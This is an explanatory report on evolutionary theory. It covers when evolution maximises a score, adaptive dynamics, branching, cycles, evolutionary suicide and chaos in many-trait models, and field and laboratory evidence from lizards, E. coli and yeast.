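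Without a score, finding the endpoint of evolution takes several steps. First, one finds the type that grows fastest in each possible environment. Next, one finds the environment that each type creates as a resident, and looks for a type that does best in the environment it creates. Biologists call such a type an uninvadable strategy. Finally, one checks that a series of successful invasions could lead to it. Metz and his colleagues remark that this procedure tends to exceed the available computer capacity in all but the simplest cases, which explains the appeal of a single function to maximise.

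### When a score exists

The theorem says that an optimisation principle exists if and only if the environment acts through one number, and a higher value of this number is better for every type. More exactly, write ρ(*X*, *E*) for the growth rate of type *X* in environment *E*. There must be a function φ that turns each environment into a number, and a function β that increases with that number, such that

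sign ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign β(*X*, φ(*E*)).

Only the sign has to match, because all we need to know is whether a type grows or shrinks. *E* can be any environment that some resident population could create.

To see why this is enough, suppose the number is the amount of food left uneaten. A resident population eats until it can only just replace itself, so each type leaves the amount of food at which it breaks even. Suppose three types break even at 10, 7 and 4 units. The first leaves 10 units, which is more than the second needs. The second therefore spreads, eats the food down to 7 units and starves out the first. The third then does the same to the second. Whichever types are present, the one with the lowest break-even level wins, so we can use minus the break-even level as the score.

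The argument also works in reverse. Suppose we already have a score ψ, and we label the environment that each type *X* creates with minus its score, φ = −ψ(*X*). The type with the higher score must win when only *X* and *Y* are available, so *Y* must grow in *X*'s environment exactly when ψ(*Y*) is greater than ψ(*X*), or equivalently when ψ(*Y*) + φ is positive. So the single number φ determines whether each type grows or shrinks, and raising it helps every type.

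Wherever evolution maximises a score of this kind, it also minimises the quality of the environment as the organisms experience it. In the food example, every successful invasion raises the resident's score and lowers the quality of the environment. As Metz and Geritz put it, "only the best possible types survive in the worst possible environment". "Worst possible" here means the worst that any available type can survive in, since a population that made the environment worse than that would shrink until conditions recovered. Metz and colleagues called the quantity that falls a *Verelendungs* principle, from the German word for impoverishment, or a pessimisation principle.

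Both parts of the condition matter. In a hypothetical pond, one microbe would hold the acidity at level 1, a second at level 2 and a third at level 3. The second grows at level 1 and the first dies off at level 2, so the second replaces the first. The third grows at level 2 and the second dies off at level 3, so the third replaces the second. The first grows at level 3 and the third dies off at level 1, so the first replaces the third. Selection goes round in circles even though acidity is the only thing that matters in this pond, because more acidity is good for some types and bad for others.

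If two numbers matter, two types can each invade the other. For example, birds that mainly eat seeds and birds that mainly eat insects each leave food for the other. Either type can spread when it is rare, so the two coexist, and neither can have the higher score.

### A test that uses only who beats whom

We often know which types can invade which but have no good description of the environment. Gyllenberg and Service (2012) gave an equivalent pair of conditions for this situation in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*. Both conditions must hold for all types *X*, *Y* and *Z*.

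- *Sign antisymmetry*: *s*(*Y*|*X*) > 0 exactly when *s*(*X*|*Y*) < 0. If *Y* can invade *X*, then *X* can't invade *Y*, and vice versa.
- *Sign transitivity*: if *s*(*Y*|*X*) ≥ 0 and *s*(*Z*|*Y*) ≥ 0, then *s*(*Z*|*X*) ≥ 0. If *Y* at least holds its own against *X*, and *Z* against *Y*, then *Z* at least holds its own against *X*.

The seed-eating and insect-eating birds violate antisymmetry because both invasion fitnesses are positive. Two microbes that poison each other also violate it, because both invasion fitnesses are negative, so whichever arrives first keeps the other out. Rock-paper-scissors satisfies antisymmetry but violates transitivity. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that a single such cycle of three types rules out an optimisation principle for the whole model, even if there are no other violations.

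Any scoring function must satisfy both conditions, because numbers do. Proving that the two conditions are sufficient is harder. They guarantee that we can rank all the types from worst to best, with ties allowed, but a ranking of infinitely many things can't always be turned into ordinary numbers. Gyllenberg and Service's proof therefore also requires invasion fitness to change smoothly enough, without jumps, as either the mutant or the resident varies. The proof extends Georg Cantor's theorem about the ordering of the rational numbers.

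### What selection maximises in the cases that qualify

Suppose that individuals of every type compete equally, so that only the total number *N* matters. Type *i* grows at a per-head rate of *r*ᵢ(1 − *N*/*K*ᵢ), where *K*ᵢ is its carrying capacity, the size at which a population of that type stops growing. A resident *X* settles at *N* = *K*ₓ, and a mutant *Y* then has an invasion fitness of

*s*(*Y*|*X*) = *r*ᵧ(1 − *K*ₓ/*K*ᵧ),

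which is positive exactly when *Y* has the larger carrying capacity. Selection therefore maximises carrying capacity. The growth rate *r* affects how quickly a type takes over but not whether it does.

For example, suppose a resident type has a carrying capacity of 100 and an *r* of 2, and a mutant has a carrying capacity of 120 and an *r* of 1. The mutant starts with a growth rate of 1 − 100/120, or about 17%. By the time the population reaches 120, the resident type is shrinking at 40%, although it would grow twice as fast as the mutant in an empty habitat. The "worst environment" in this model is the most crowded one. Selection has made the population larger, with no lasting gain in mean fitness.

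Metz and colleagues work through a similar case in which birds need nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each bird that gets a site raises two young (the model ignores sex), and half of the nesting adults and their young survive the winter. In spring, 150 birds compete for the 100 sites. A mutant that raises three young multiplies its numbers by 4/3 each year and takes over, after which 200 birds compete for the same 100 sites. Selection has maximised the number of young per nest, and a bird's chance of getting a nest has dropped from two in three to one in two.

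*The nest site lottery* (Argasinski and Broom, 2013) analyses a continuous version in which newborns compete for the sites that dead adults leave vacant. A mutant invades if it has more births per death than the residents, and its invasion makes the population grow. When several types tie for the most births per death, selection favours the one with the fastest turnover.

Even when selection does maximise a score, the population needn't grow. In one example from Metz and colleagues' paper, types differ in how much pressure each individual puts on the shared environment. Call the total pressure *E*, and suppose that a frugal type multiplies by 9/(1 + *E*)² each year and a greedy type by 4/(1 + *E*). Each frugal individual adds 1 unit of pressure and each greedy one adds 3. On its own, the frugal type settles at a density of 2, with *E* = 2. A greedy mutant then multiplies by 4/3 a year and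 spreads until *E* = 3, at which point the frugal type is shrinking to 9/16 of its numbers each year. Because each greedy individual adds 3 units of pressure, the population's density is now only 1, half of what it was before. The score in this model measures how much pressure a type can tolerate, regardless of how much it causes.

Crowding can also change *what* selection maximises, even if nothing else about the organism changes. Metz and colleagues model an animal that can mature early and reproduce slowly or mature late and reproduce faster. Adults produce *T* − 1 offspring per unit of time, where *T* is the age at maturity. The table gives the value of *T* that evolves if the death rate without crowding is 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults.

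| Effect of crowding | What selection maximises | Age at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the death rate equally at all ages | Growth rate per head in an uncrowded environment | 3.6 |
| Divides all birth rates by the same factor | Expected lifetime offspring in an uncrowded environment | 5.0 |
| Raises the death rate of juveniles only | The highest juvenile death rate the type can withstand | 3.2 |

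In every row, the winner is the type that can withstand the most crowding. Biologists have most often treated one of the first two quantities as what evolution maximises, but the two give different answers for the same animal. A biologist who picks one is assuming something about how crowding works, whether or not they state it.

Morozov, Kuzenkov and Arashkevich (2019), in *Modelling optimal behavioural strategies in structured populations using a novel theoretical framework*, found the same problem in research on zooplankton, tiny drifting animals, many of which swim up to feed at night and back down by day. Researchers had modelled this migration by maximising different measures, including reproductive value, survival, and food intake divided by mortality, and their predictions clearly differed. Morozov and colleagues instead derive the score from a population model. In their model, all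 strategies face the same source of extra deaths, but some are more sensitive to it than others. The score is a strategy's growth rate without those deaths, divided by its sensitivity to them.

### How rare these cases are

Metz and Geritz consider models with an optimisation principle "exceedingly rare" among realistic ones. Gyllenberg and colleagues agree, and call such models highly untypical from a mathematical point of view. They say the models are nevertheless common in textbooks because people simplify to keep the mathematics easy. In a later version of *When does evolution optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) concluded that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that several studies have reached a similar conclusion about larger systems, up to whole ecosystems.

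This rests on modellers' judgement about which models are realistic, not on a count of wild populations, and in 1996 Metz and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet say which kinds of physiology would meet their condition. But the judgement is plausible. Most organisms face more than one pressure that depends on their numbers, such as food shortage, disease and predators, and it would be surprising if these always combined into a single number that ranked environments in the same order for every type.

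Biologists who assume that animals maximise something often make good predictions, even though optimisation principles are rare. Gyllenberg and colleagues convincingly explain this by pointing out that an uninvadable strategy maximises invasion fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment in the field and calculates the best strategy for it will often get the right answer, because the measurement already includes the animals' effect on their surroundings. The method fails when the environment is about to change. For example, it can't predict how a fish population will evolve under a new fishing regime without also predicting the environment that the evolved fish will produce.

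Some models miss the condition only narrowly, and Metz and Geritz investigated what these retain. In a model that qualifies exactly, one can always write invasion fitness as

*s*(*Y*|*X*) = *f*(*Y*, *X*) × (ψ(*Y*) − ψ(*X*)),

where ψ is the score and *f* is always positive. They call a model weakly frequency-dependent if its invasion fitness is close to some function of this form, not only in its values but also in its slopes and curvatures. If it is close enough, and the score has a finite number of well-separated peaks and valleys, most of the picture survives. Mutants with higher scores nearly always replace residents with lower ones. A population that changes by small steps moves almost directly uphill and comes to rest near a peak, where no similar mutant can invade. A ring of three types is still possible, but only if their scores are almost tied.

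Close to the ideal case, the main new feature is that two types can sometimes coexist. They do so only in small parts of the range of possibilities, and only temporarily, because further mutations eventually return the population to a single type. Further from the ideal case, a population may instead split permanently into two types or change chaotically.

These results assume that offspring are copies of their parent. With sexual inheritance, they hold until the population gets close to a peak, where heterozygote advantage may appear, as in the sickle-cell example. Metz and Geritz think this hardly matters in practice, since real populations are always scattered around the predicted point. A more serious limitation is that nobody has a general method for finding the approximate score. Even for models that qualify exactly, the known general construction takes infinitely many steps, and the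 scores biologists use came from insight into particular models.

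## Do continuously varying traits evolve to a resting point?

A single trait in a single species usually does evolve to a resting point, but the population may then split into two groups that evolve apart. When several species or many traits evolve together, the traits can also cycle forever or keep changing without repeating. In some models, selection drives the population extinct.

Rock, paper and scissors are a fixed set of types, and selection only changes how common each one is. Body size is different because mutation can always produce a slightly larger or smaller body than any that exists. Biologists study such traits with adaptive dynamics, the theory of how continuous traits evolve through successive small mutations when selection depends on the makeup of the population. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, describes the theory's task as finding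 the states that no mutant can invade and working out how evolution reaches them.

### One mutant at a time

In this theory, a modeller starts with a population whose members all have the trait value *X* and whose numbers have settled at an ecological balance, where births match deaths. The modeller then introduces one mutant with a slightly different value *Y* and calculates its invasion fitness, *s*(*Y*|*X*). If this is positive and the mutant's line survives its first few generations, it normally replaces the residents completely. Once the numbers settle again, the modeller introduces the next mutant.

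If the steps are tiny, this staircase of replacements looks like a smooth path. The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics describes it:

d*X*/d*t* = *N* θ σ² *G*(*X*).

*N* is the effective population size, θ is the probability that a birth produces a mutant, and σ² is the variance of the mutational steps. *G* is the selection gradient, the slope of *s*(*Y*|*X*) as *Y* moves away from *X*. If *G* is positive, slightly larger mutants can invade and the trait increases.

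The equation contains the square of the step size because larger steps speed up evolution in two ways. A favourable mutation that is twice as large gives about twice the advantage, so the mutant is about twice as likely to survive its risky first generations. If it takes over, it moves the trait twice as far. Doubling the step size therefore makes evolution about four times as fast.

Metz and Geritz list the four assumptions: mutations are so rare that the fate of each is settled before the next arrives, offspring are copies of a single parent, fitness varies smoothly with the trait, and mutational steps are small. The first two can be relaxed quite a bit if the last two hold. For sexual organisms with two copies of each gene, for example, the right-hand side of the equation doubles. Mathematicians have proved only for a standard kind of model, and only away from resting points, that a successful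 small-step mutant replaces the residents, but Metz and Geritz think the result holds much more widely.

A single trait in one species can't cycle under this equation, for the same reason that two competing types can't. The trait either approaches a point where *G* is zero or keeps increasing or decreasing without limit. With several traits, cycling is still impossible if the model has an optimisation principle, because the selection gradient then always points in the direction that raises the score fastest. If mutations are small, the population may still end up on a peak that is lower than the highest one.

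### Arriving and staying

We can't tell from a zero gradient whether a population would evolve towards that point from nearby. We also can't tell whether mutants could invade a population already there, which is a separate property.

To see why, measure the trait so that the resting point is at zero. For one trait, the approximation that Metz and Geritz use near a resting point can be written as

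*s*(*Y*|*X*) ≈ (*Y* − *X*)(*pX* + *qY*),

where *p* and *q* are constants that depend on the ecology. For a mutant very close to the resident, the selection gradient is (*p* + *q*)*X*, so evolution approaches zero if *p* + *q* is negative. For a resident exactly at zero, a mutant's invasion fitness is *qY*², so nearby mutants can't invade if *q* is negative.

| | Nearby mutants can't invade (*q* < 0) | Nearby mutants can invade (*q* > 0) |
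|---|---|---|
| Evolution approaches the point (*p* + *q* < 0) | The population arrives and stays | The population arrives and then splits |
| Evolution moves away from the point (*p* + *q* > 0) | The population stays only if it starts exactly there | The population neither arrives nor stays |

The usual name for an uninvadable strategy, "evolutionarily stable", can mislead because, in the bottom-left case, a population that starts slightly to one side of such a strategy may evolve further away from it. Metz and Geritz therefore prefer "evolutionarily steady".

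If the model has an optimisation principle, *p* equals *q*. Both properties then depend on the same sign, so every point that evolution approaches is also one that nearby mutants can't invade. The top-right case needs frequency dependence.

### A population that evolves to a fitness minimum

In the earlier model of crowding, individuals of every type competed equally, and selection maximised carrying capacity. Suppose instead that similar individuals compete more, as birds with similar beaks might because they eat similar seeds. Let the carrying capacity follow a bell curve centred on zero with a width (standard deviation) of 2, and let the strength of competition between two individuals follow a bell curve of width 1:

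*K*(*X*) = *K*₀ exp(−*X*²/8) and α(*Y*, *X*) = exp(−(*Y* − *X*)²/2).

With the maximum growth rate set to 1, the invasion fitness is

*s*(*Y*|*X*) = 1 − α(*Y*, *X*) *K*(*X*)/*K*(*Y*).

This is the formula that Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, use for competition within one species.

Suppose the residents are at 2. A mutant at 1.9 grows at about 5%, while a mutant at 2.1 shrinks at about 5%. Once the mutant at 1.9 has taken over, the old type would shrink at about 4% if it were reintroduced. The selection gradient is −*X*/4, so the population moves towards the centre from either side and slows as it gets close.

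When the population is at the centre, a mutant one unit away feels only 61% of the competition that residents feel from each other. Its carrying capacity is lower, which multiplies the effect of that competition by *K*(0)/*K*(1), or 1.13. Its growth rate is therefore 1 − 0.61 × 1.13, or about 0.31. A mutant one unit away on the other side does equally well, and every other trait value also has a positive invasion fitness. Selection favoured every step towards the centre, yet the population has arrived at a fitness minimum. The centre has the highest carrying capacity, but all the residents there compete for the same food.

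Biologists call the resulting split evolutionary branching. If mutations change the trait by 0.1, a resident and its mutant can coexist once the midpoint between them is within 0.2 of the centre. Each can then invade the other, so neither disappears, and selection pushes them apart. With equal numbers on each side, they come to rest at about −0.99 and +0.99. Both points are fitness minima too. A mutant at 2 would grow at about 0.22 and one at 0 at about 0.05, so each branch can split again.

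Branching in this model requires competition to be narrower than the range of traits that the habitat can support. If competition has a width of 3 instead of 1, a mutant population one unit from the centre shrinks at about 7%, and the original population stays where it is.

Metz, Staňková and Johansson (2015), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics for life histories*, point out that the canonical equation fails at a branching point, because it assumes a nearly uniform population and variation builds up there. Sex makes branching harder, because matings between the two branches keep producing intermediates. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2018), in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, acknowledge that a sexual species can split only if like tends to mate with like. They think such mating is likely to evolve when selection is strong enough to split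 an asexual population, although it also depends on population size and other factors.

### Predators that chase their prey

Two species can keep each other evolving even if only one trait evolves in each. Ispolatov and Doebeli cite a 1995 study by Dieckmann, Marrow and Law in which the traits of a predator and its prey evolve in cycles. A toy model invented for this report shows how.

Suppose that predators are best at catching prey that match their own size. Let *x* be the size of the prey and *y* the size of the predators, both measured from the size that would suit the prey best if there were no predators. The sizes evolve at the rates

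d*x*/d*t* = 2(*x* − *y*) − *x* − *x*³

d*y*/d*t* = *c*(*x* − *y*).

The term 2(*x* − *y*) pushes the prey away from the predators' size, −*x* pulls them back towards their own best size, and −*x*³ prevents extreme sizes. Predators always evolve towards the size of their prey, at a speed set by *c*.

The only resting point is *x* = *y* = 0. Both species settle there if *c* is greater than 1, because the predators keep up closely enough, but they cycle forever if *c* is less than 1. When the prey are slightly larger than the predators, the prey evolve to be larger still, and the predators follow. As the predators catch up, the prey gain less by being large, so they shrink back towards their own best size and pass the predators on the way. The prey now escape by being small, and the predators follow them in that direction.

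With three species, traits can evolve less regularly. Ispolatov and Doebeli mention a food-chain model in which each species has one trait and the traits evolve chaotically.

Cycles can also fade. *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (2026) analyses a model with two types of prey and two matching types of predator, with frequent mutation between types. If individuals compete with others of their own species, the cycles can't continue indefinitely. Either all four types reach a steady balance, only the two prey types remain, or only the two predator types remain. This doesn't contradict the 1995 study, which modelled continuous traits rather than a few distinct types. But competition within a species is common, and a model that leaves it out may make cycles look more durable than they are.

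The numbers of predators and prey can also cycle, and then there is no steady balance for a mutant to invade. Earlier theorists dealt with this by averaging a rare mutant's growth rate over one full cycle of the resident population. *Mutant invasion in stochastic individual-based models with cyclic resident dynamics* (2026) notes that the usual derivations, which start from the random births and deaths of individuals, didn't cover this case.

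### Selection that drives a population extinct

Trees grow tall to get light, but a tall trunk takes a lot of wood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra metre of height halves the number of trees a forest can support. Suppose too that a tree one metre taller than its neighbours faces a quarter as much competition from them as they face from each other, while a tree one metre shorter faces four times as much.

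The same formula for invasion fitness gives a taller mutant a growth rate of 1 − ¼ × 2, or 0.5. Once it has taken over, the shorter type declines at a rate of 1, because 1 − 4 × ½ = −1. These rates are the same at every height, so taller trees always replace shorter ones. A forest of 10,000 trees shrinks to 5,000, then 2,500, and after 14 replacements it can support less than one tree. Theorists call this evolutionary suicide. A real forest would probably die out sooner through bad luck. If the trees needed at least 1,000 neighbours for pollination, the forest would die out after the fourth replacement, which would leave only 625 trees.

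In this model, height is the optimisation principle, and selection reliably maximises it until the forest dies out. Metz and Geritz's rule that the best types end up in the worst environment usually stops short of extinction, because evolution runs out of types that can withstand worse conditions, but here a taller tree is always possible. The forest would survive if carrying capacity fell increasingly steeply with height, because a taller mutant can't invade once an extra metre cuts carrying capacity by more than three quarters.

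The standard theory leaves out this kind of extinction. Metz and Geritz explain that theorists usually treat populations as infinitely large, though limited in density, because a small population might die out before it reached an uninvadable state. This simplifies the mathematics, but a theorist who finds such a state must still check that it supports enough individuals for the population to survive.

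### Many traits at once

The examples so far have one trait per species, but an animal's success in competition may depend on dozens. Ispolatov and Doebeli studied a single species with *d* traits, using the competition model above in a more general form. The carrying capacity is highest when every trait is zero, and competition depends on all the traits together. Trait *i* then evolves at the rate

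d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σⱼₖ *a*ᵢⱼₖ*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢ³.

The coefficient *b*ᵢⱼ measures how the value of trait *j* affects selection on trait *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼₖ measures how traits *j* and *k* affect it in combination. The last term comes from the carrying capacity and keeps the traits within a limited range.

Nobody knows these coefficients for a real organism, so Ispolatov and Doebeli drew them at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each number of traits, they drew 50 sets of coefficients and followed evolution from random starting points, usually four per set. To classify a path, they nudged it slightly and measured how quickly the gap between the nudged path and the original grew or shrank. If the gap shrinks, the traits are settling. If it stays about the same size, the traits are following a regular or nearly regular cycle. If it grows exponentially, the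 path is chaotic, so a tiny difference now can lead to a large one later.

Chaos became noticeable at about 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35. Above 75, nearly every evolutionary path was chaotic. Many of these paths covered almost the whole available range of traits, so the populations weren't just fluctuating around an optimum. When Ispolatov and Doebeli removed the interactions between traits, evolution always settled.

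Chaos would make long-term evolution unpredictable even with a constant climate and no other species. In one run with 150 traits, two paths that began 0.001 apart looked identical for a long time on a plot of two traits, then went to completely different places. A mutation arriving a little earlier or later could have a similar effect. Ispolatov and Doebeli connect this to Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether life would turn out the same if we could replay its history.

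They also offer a rough explanation for the trend. Chaos is likely if every resting point is unstable in at least one direction. They estimate that any given direction is stable with a probability of 0.85, so a point is stable in all *d* directions with a probability of 0.85 to the power *d*. Assuming 3*d* resting points, the chance that none of them is fully stable is

(1 − 0.85^*d*)^(3*d*).

This gives about 2% for 15 traits, 70% for 35 and 99.9% for 75, which is close to the simulations. However, the number of resting points it assumes looks wrong. Two independent traits with three resting values each have nine resting points, not six, and *d* equations of this kind can have up to 3^*d* solutions. For 15 traits, that is up to about 14 million instead of 45. With a number close to that, the formula would predict almost no chaos. The simulations don't depend on the formula, so their results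 stand, but the formula isn't a good reason to expect the trend in other models.

Ispolatov and Doebeli also give an exact result for the simpler case in which selection is linear, with only the *b*ᵢⱼ terms. Citing the mathematician Alan Edelman, they put the probability of oscillation at

1 − 2^(−*d*(*d* − 1)/4).

This rises quickly with *d*, but it includes oscillations that die away. For comparison, Doebeli and Ispolatov's later paper reports how often evolution settled in simulations with random *b*ᵢⱼ terms and the same cubic limit.

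| Number of traits | Probability of oscillation in the linear case | Share of simulations that never settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 65% | 19% |
| 4 | 88% | 26% |

With two traits, random oscillations are as likely to grow as to shrink, which is why the second percentage is about half the first. With four traits, most populations oscillate, but about three quarters of all populations still come to rest.

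### What happens as species accumulate

A population with many traits may never reach a branching point. *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2015) argues that this route to splitting becomes less likely as the number of traits grows. But Doebeli and Ispolatov report that a population can also split while it is still evolving, at right angles to the direction in which selection is pushing it. They also note that a split generally begins more easily when there are more traits.

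In 2018, Doebeli and Ispolatov studied what happens after repeated splits. They simulated species with two, three or four traits, using random coefficients and a rule that similar individuals compete more. Every so often the program split a lineage into two nearly identical ones, which then either diverged or didn't. Doebeli and Ispolatov capped the number of lineages to compare species-poor and species-rich communities, and ran 100 simulations at each cap.

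A lineage evolving alone usually settled at a resting point. With a moderate number of lineages, each affected how the others evolved, and their traits often kept changing indefinitely. As a community approached the largest number of lineages it could hold, this change nearly always died down. In one example with three traits, a community capped at 12 lineages kept fluctuating irregularly. When Doebeli and Ispolatov raised the cap, the community filled with about 30 lineages, and their average speed of evolution was more than sixty times lower. They compare this to a gas condensing into a liquid and then a crystal, because neighbouring lineages restrict each other's movement. They also tested an example with two other methods, one of which tracked individual organisms, and found a similar slowdown.

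The number of lineages that can coexist rises exponentially with the number of traits, so Doebeli and Ispolatov couldn't simulate full communities with more than four traits. They expect evolution to slow down in those communities too, provided that similarity in each trait increases competition. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it with the numbers of traits at which a single species almost always evolved chaotically. Their model also left out predators, sex and geography.

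The community in the three-trait example was coming to rest even though its thirty lineages, with three traits each, had 90 evolving quantities. Nearly all of the earlier random systems with more than 75 were chaotic. The number of evolving quantities therefore doesn't determine by itself whether evolution is chaotic. In the full community, competition between similar lineages links those quantities.

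### How far the result depends on random coefficients

Evolution cannot cycle if the selection gradient is the slope of one fixed function of the traits, because evolution can then only increase that function. Mathematicians call this a gradient system. For the linear terms, it requires *b*ᵢⱼ to equal *b*ⱼᵢ for every pair of traits, so that trait *j* affects selection on trait *i* exactly as *i* affects selection on *j*. With 15 traits, that means 105 exact equalities. Ispolatov and Doebeli's method draws the coefficients independently at random, so it has essentially no chance of producing a gradient system.

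They defend the method by arguing that any smooth model looks like theirs when approximated with linear and quadratic terms, so realistic models are among those they sampled from. If nearly all of those are chaotic, a realistic one probably is too. This would follow if the coefficients in nature were also random. But if individuals compete for a single resource, such as light, every coefficient depends on how the traits affect access to it, so the coefficients are not independent. A random draw would also almost never produce a model with an optimisation principle, but we can construct one by assuming a simple enough ecology.

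The approximation is also reliable only for small trait values, and the chaotic paths go far from zero. In the original simulations, the range of each trait grew with the number of traits. If 15 traits each had a value of 5, the carrying capacity would be about exp(−2,344) of its maximum, too little for even one organism. Ispolatov and Doebeli partly answer this by weakening the interactions as they add traits. The range then stays about the same, and the results are qualitatively similar. They also say there is little direct evidence on how many traits affect competition in real species, or on how those traits interact.

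*Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models* (Mahadevan and Fisher, 2024) tested the role of symmetry more directly. In its main model, microbial strains compete for 50 resources. Each strain has one set of numbers for how much it grows on each resource and another for how much of each resource it uses up. The correlation between the two sets, κ, measures symmetry. If κ is 1, all strains convert resources into growth equally efficiently, and every successful invasion increases the same quantity. Mahadevan and Fisher began with one strain and added random new strains one at a time, letting the populations settle after each addition.

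With κ at 0.4, the community levelled off at about ten strains. New strains kept replacing old ones at a steady average rate, and invasion stopped getting harder. With κ at 1, invasion kept getting harder and there was no steady state. Mahadevan and Fisher conclude that when strains interact through resources, any departure from perfect symmetry is enough to keep evolution going. They add that perfectly equal efficiency doesn't occur in real organisms.

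This strengthens the case against expecting evolution to come to rest, because at least one plausible kind of ecology behaves like the random models. But in a second model, in which strains affect each other directly, evolution kept slowing down with only weak asymmetry, and a handful of strains came to make up a large share of the community. Also, the newcomers in these models were unrelated strains or mutants with large effects, so the results don't necessarily apply to the small steps of adaptive dynamics.

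Metz and Geritz found that a population evolving in small steps comes to rest near a peak if its ecology is close enough to one with an optimisation principle. Mahadevan and Fisher describe earlier work, also with small steps, on nearly uniform populations with very many traits, in which even slight feedback from the environment kept the population wandering. The two results are compatible because Metz and Geritz assume a limited number of well-separated peaks. With very many traits, a population can spend a long time among saddles, where some directions lead up and others down, and the peaks it eventually reaches may be barely stable. A population with a hundred traits may therefore need an ecology much closer to the ideal to come to rest than a population with two.

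## Do real populations cycle or settle?

Some real populations do cycle, but biologists have few clear cases, and the weather may sustain the cycle in the best-studied one. Frequency-dependent selection, which makes such cycles possible, is much more common. It often leads a population to settle at an equilibrium, or lets two lineages coexist while both continue to change.

Field biologists can count each type in a population year after year, but they can rarely be sure what drives the changes. Experimenters working with microbes can freeze samples, thaw them later and make descendants compete with their ancestors, though in conditions much simpler than those in nature.

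### Lizards with three kinds of male

Male side-blotched lizards near Los Banos, California, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males look like females, hold no territory and mate secretly in other males' territories. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males mate with females in orange males' territories, and blue males keep yellow males away from their mates.

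In 1996, Barry Sinervo and C. M. Lively described this as a game of rock-paper-scissors (main pages reproduced in Hilbe 2025, *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*). They worked on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995, and from 1991 mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males a year. Blue males peaked in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The maps also linked the cycle to its supposed cause. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females a blue male had to himself by about 0.11, while a yellow male gained 0.23 of a female for each orange neighbour. But the six years included only one full cycle, which a few unusual years could produce by chance.

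Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used a much longer record in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*. In yearly counts from 1990 to 2013, the colours rose and fell in frequency every four to five years. The record covers about five cycles and, because most of these lizards breed in only one year, more than twenty generations. In 1999, the researchers had also stocked three other outcrops with young from laboratory crosses, making a different colour the most common on each. About 52% of the colour genes were orange on one outcrop and 56% were yellow on another.

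When Friedman and colleagues fitted a game to the counts, they found the expected circle of winners, but also that each colour does worst when it is common. In constant conditions, a population playing this game would spiral inwards and, even from a very uneven start, settle within about eight years at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. In their model, summer heat and crowding change the payoffs every year, so the resting point keeps shifting and the population keeps moving towards it. Shared weather would also explain why the four outcrops, which started out of step, were cycling roughly together within a decade. If they are right, these lizard populations cycle because their environment keeps changing, whereas in the simplest version of the game the cycle continues even in constant conditions.

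The weather can't be the whole explanation, because experiments show that a male's success depends on his neighbours. In *An experimental test of frequency-dependent selection on male mating strategy*, Bleay, Comendant and Sinervo (2007) changed how common each colour was in six wild populations and used DNA to identify the fathers of the young. They report that each strategy's success depended on its frequency. Because they set the frequencies, this is better evidence of cause than yearly counts.

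Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that the three colours come from two variants of one gene, not three as biologists had long assumed. All 44 of the orange males they tested had two copies of one variant, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Most yellow males were genetically like blue ones. Corl and colleagues think that such a male turns yellow if he can't get a territory, and some yellow males do become blue when a territory opens up. In 14 years of field counts, blue and yellow tended to rise and fall together while orange did the opposite. This fits the new genetics but fits less well with the sequence of 1991 to 1995, when blue and yellow peaked in different years.

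The discovery also changes what can explain the cycle. Two types can't cycle under the replicator equation, but lizards breed in yearly steps, so selection can overshoot from one year to the next. Corl and colleagues found that one version of their two-variant model cycles every six generations, close to the five years seen in nature, while the three-variant model takes 44. But to get the six-generation cycle, they assumed that 30% more males turn blue than would be best for them. Other versions of the model settle. The simulations therefore show that two variants can produce a cycle, but they don't yet explain why these lizard populations cycle.

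### Microbes that poison their rivals

Strains of *Escherichia coli* can play the same game with a toxin. A strain that makes the toxin kills sensitive bacteria. Making the toxin slows growth, so a resistant strain that doesn't make it outgrows the producer. Resistance also slows growth, so the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one.

Ben Kerr and colleagues grew three such strains together in 2002. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three survived when the bacteria interacted only with close neighbours, but a single strain took over when they mixed freely. The likely reason is that toxin in a well-mixed flask reaches every cell. Once it has killed the sensitive strain, nothing is left that can beat the resistant one. On a surface, each strain loses ground along one border and gains it along another, so the patches move. Each spot then cycles through the strains, but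 each strain's share of the whole plate can stay fairly steady, so a biologist who sampled the whole plate might report that the population had settled.

In yeast, evolution has produced a strain that often loses to its own ancestor. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (2020), Buskirk, Rokes and Lang took strains from three points in the history of one population and made them compete with each other. The population was one of about 600 that their laboratory had earlier evolved for 1,000 generations.

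| Contest | Advantage of the later strain |
|---|---|
| Generation 335 against generation 0 | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 0 | Often negative, but positive if the later strain starts out common enough |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 0 without its virus | 4.3% |

If the advantages simply added up, the last generation would beat the ancestor by about 5%. It doesn't, because the ancestor carries a virus that makes a toxin and protects its host from that toxin. Virus particles compete with each other inside each yeast cell, and mutants that make no toxin outcompete those that do. By generation 335, the population had stopped making the toxin. Immunity was then no longer useful, and by generation 1,000 the population had lost that too. Meanwhile, the yeast's own genes had improved, so the last generation beats an ancestor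 without the virus.

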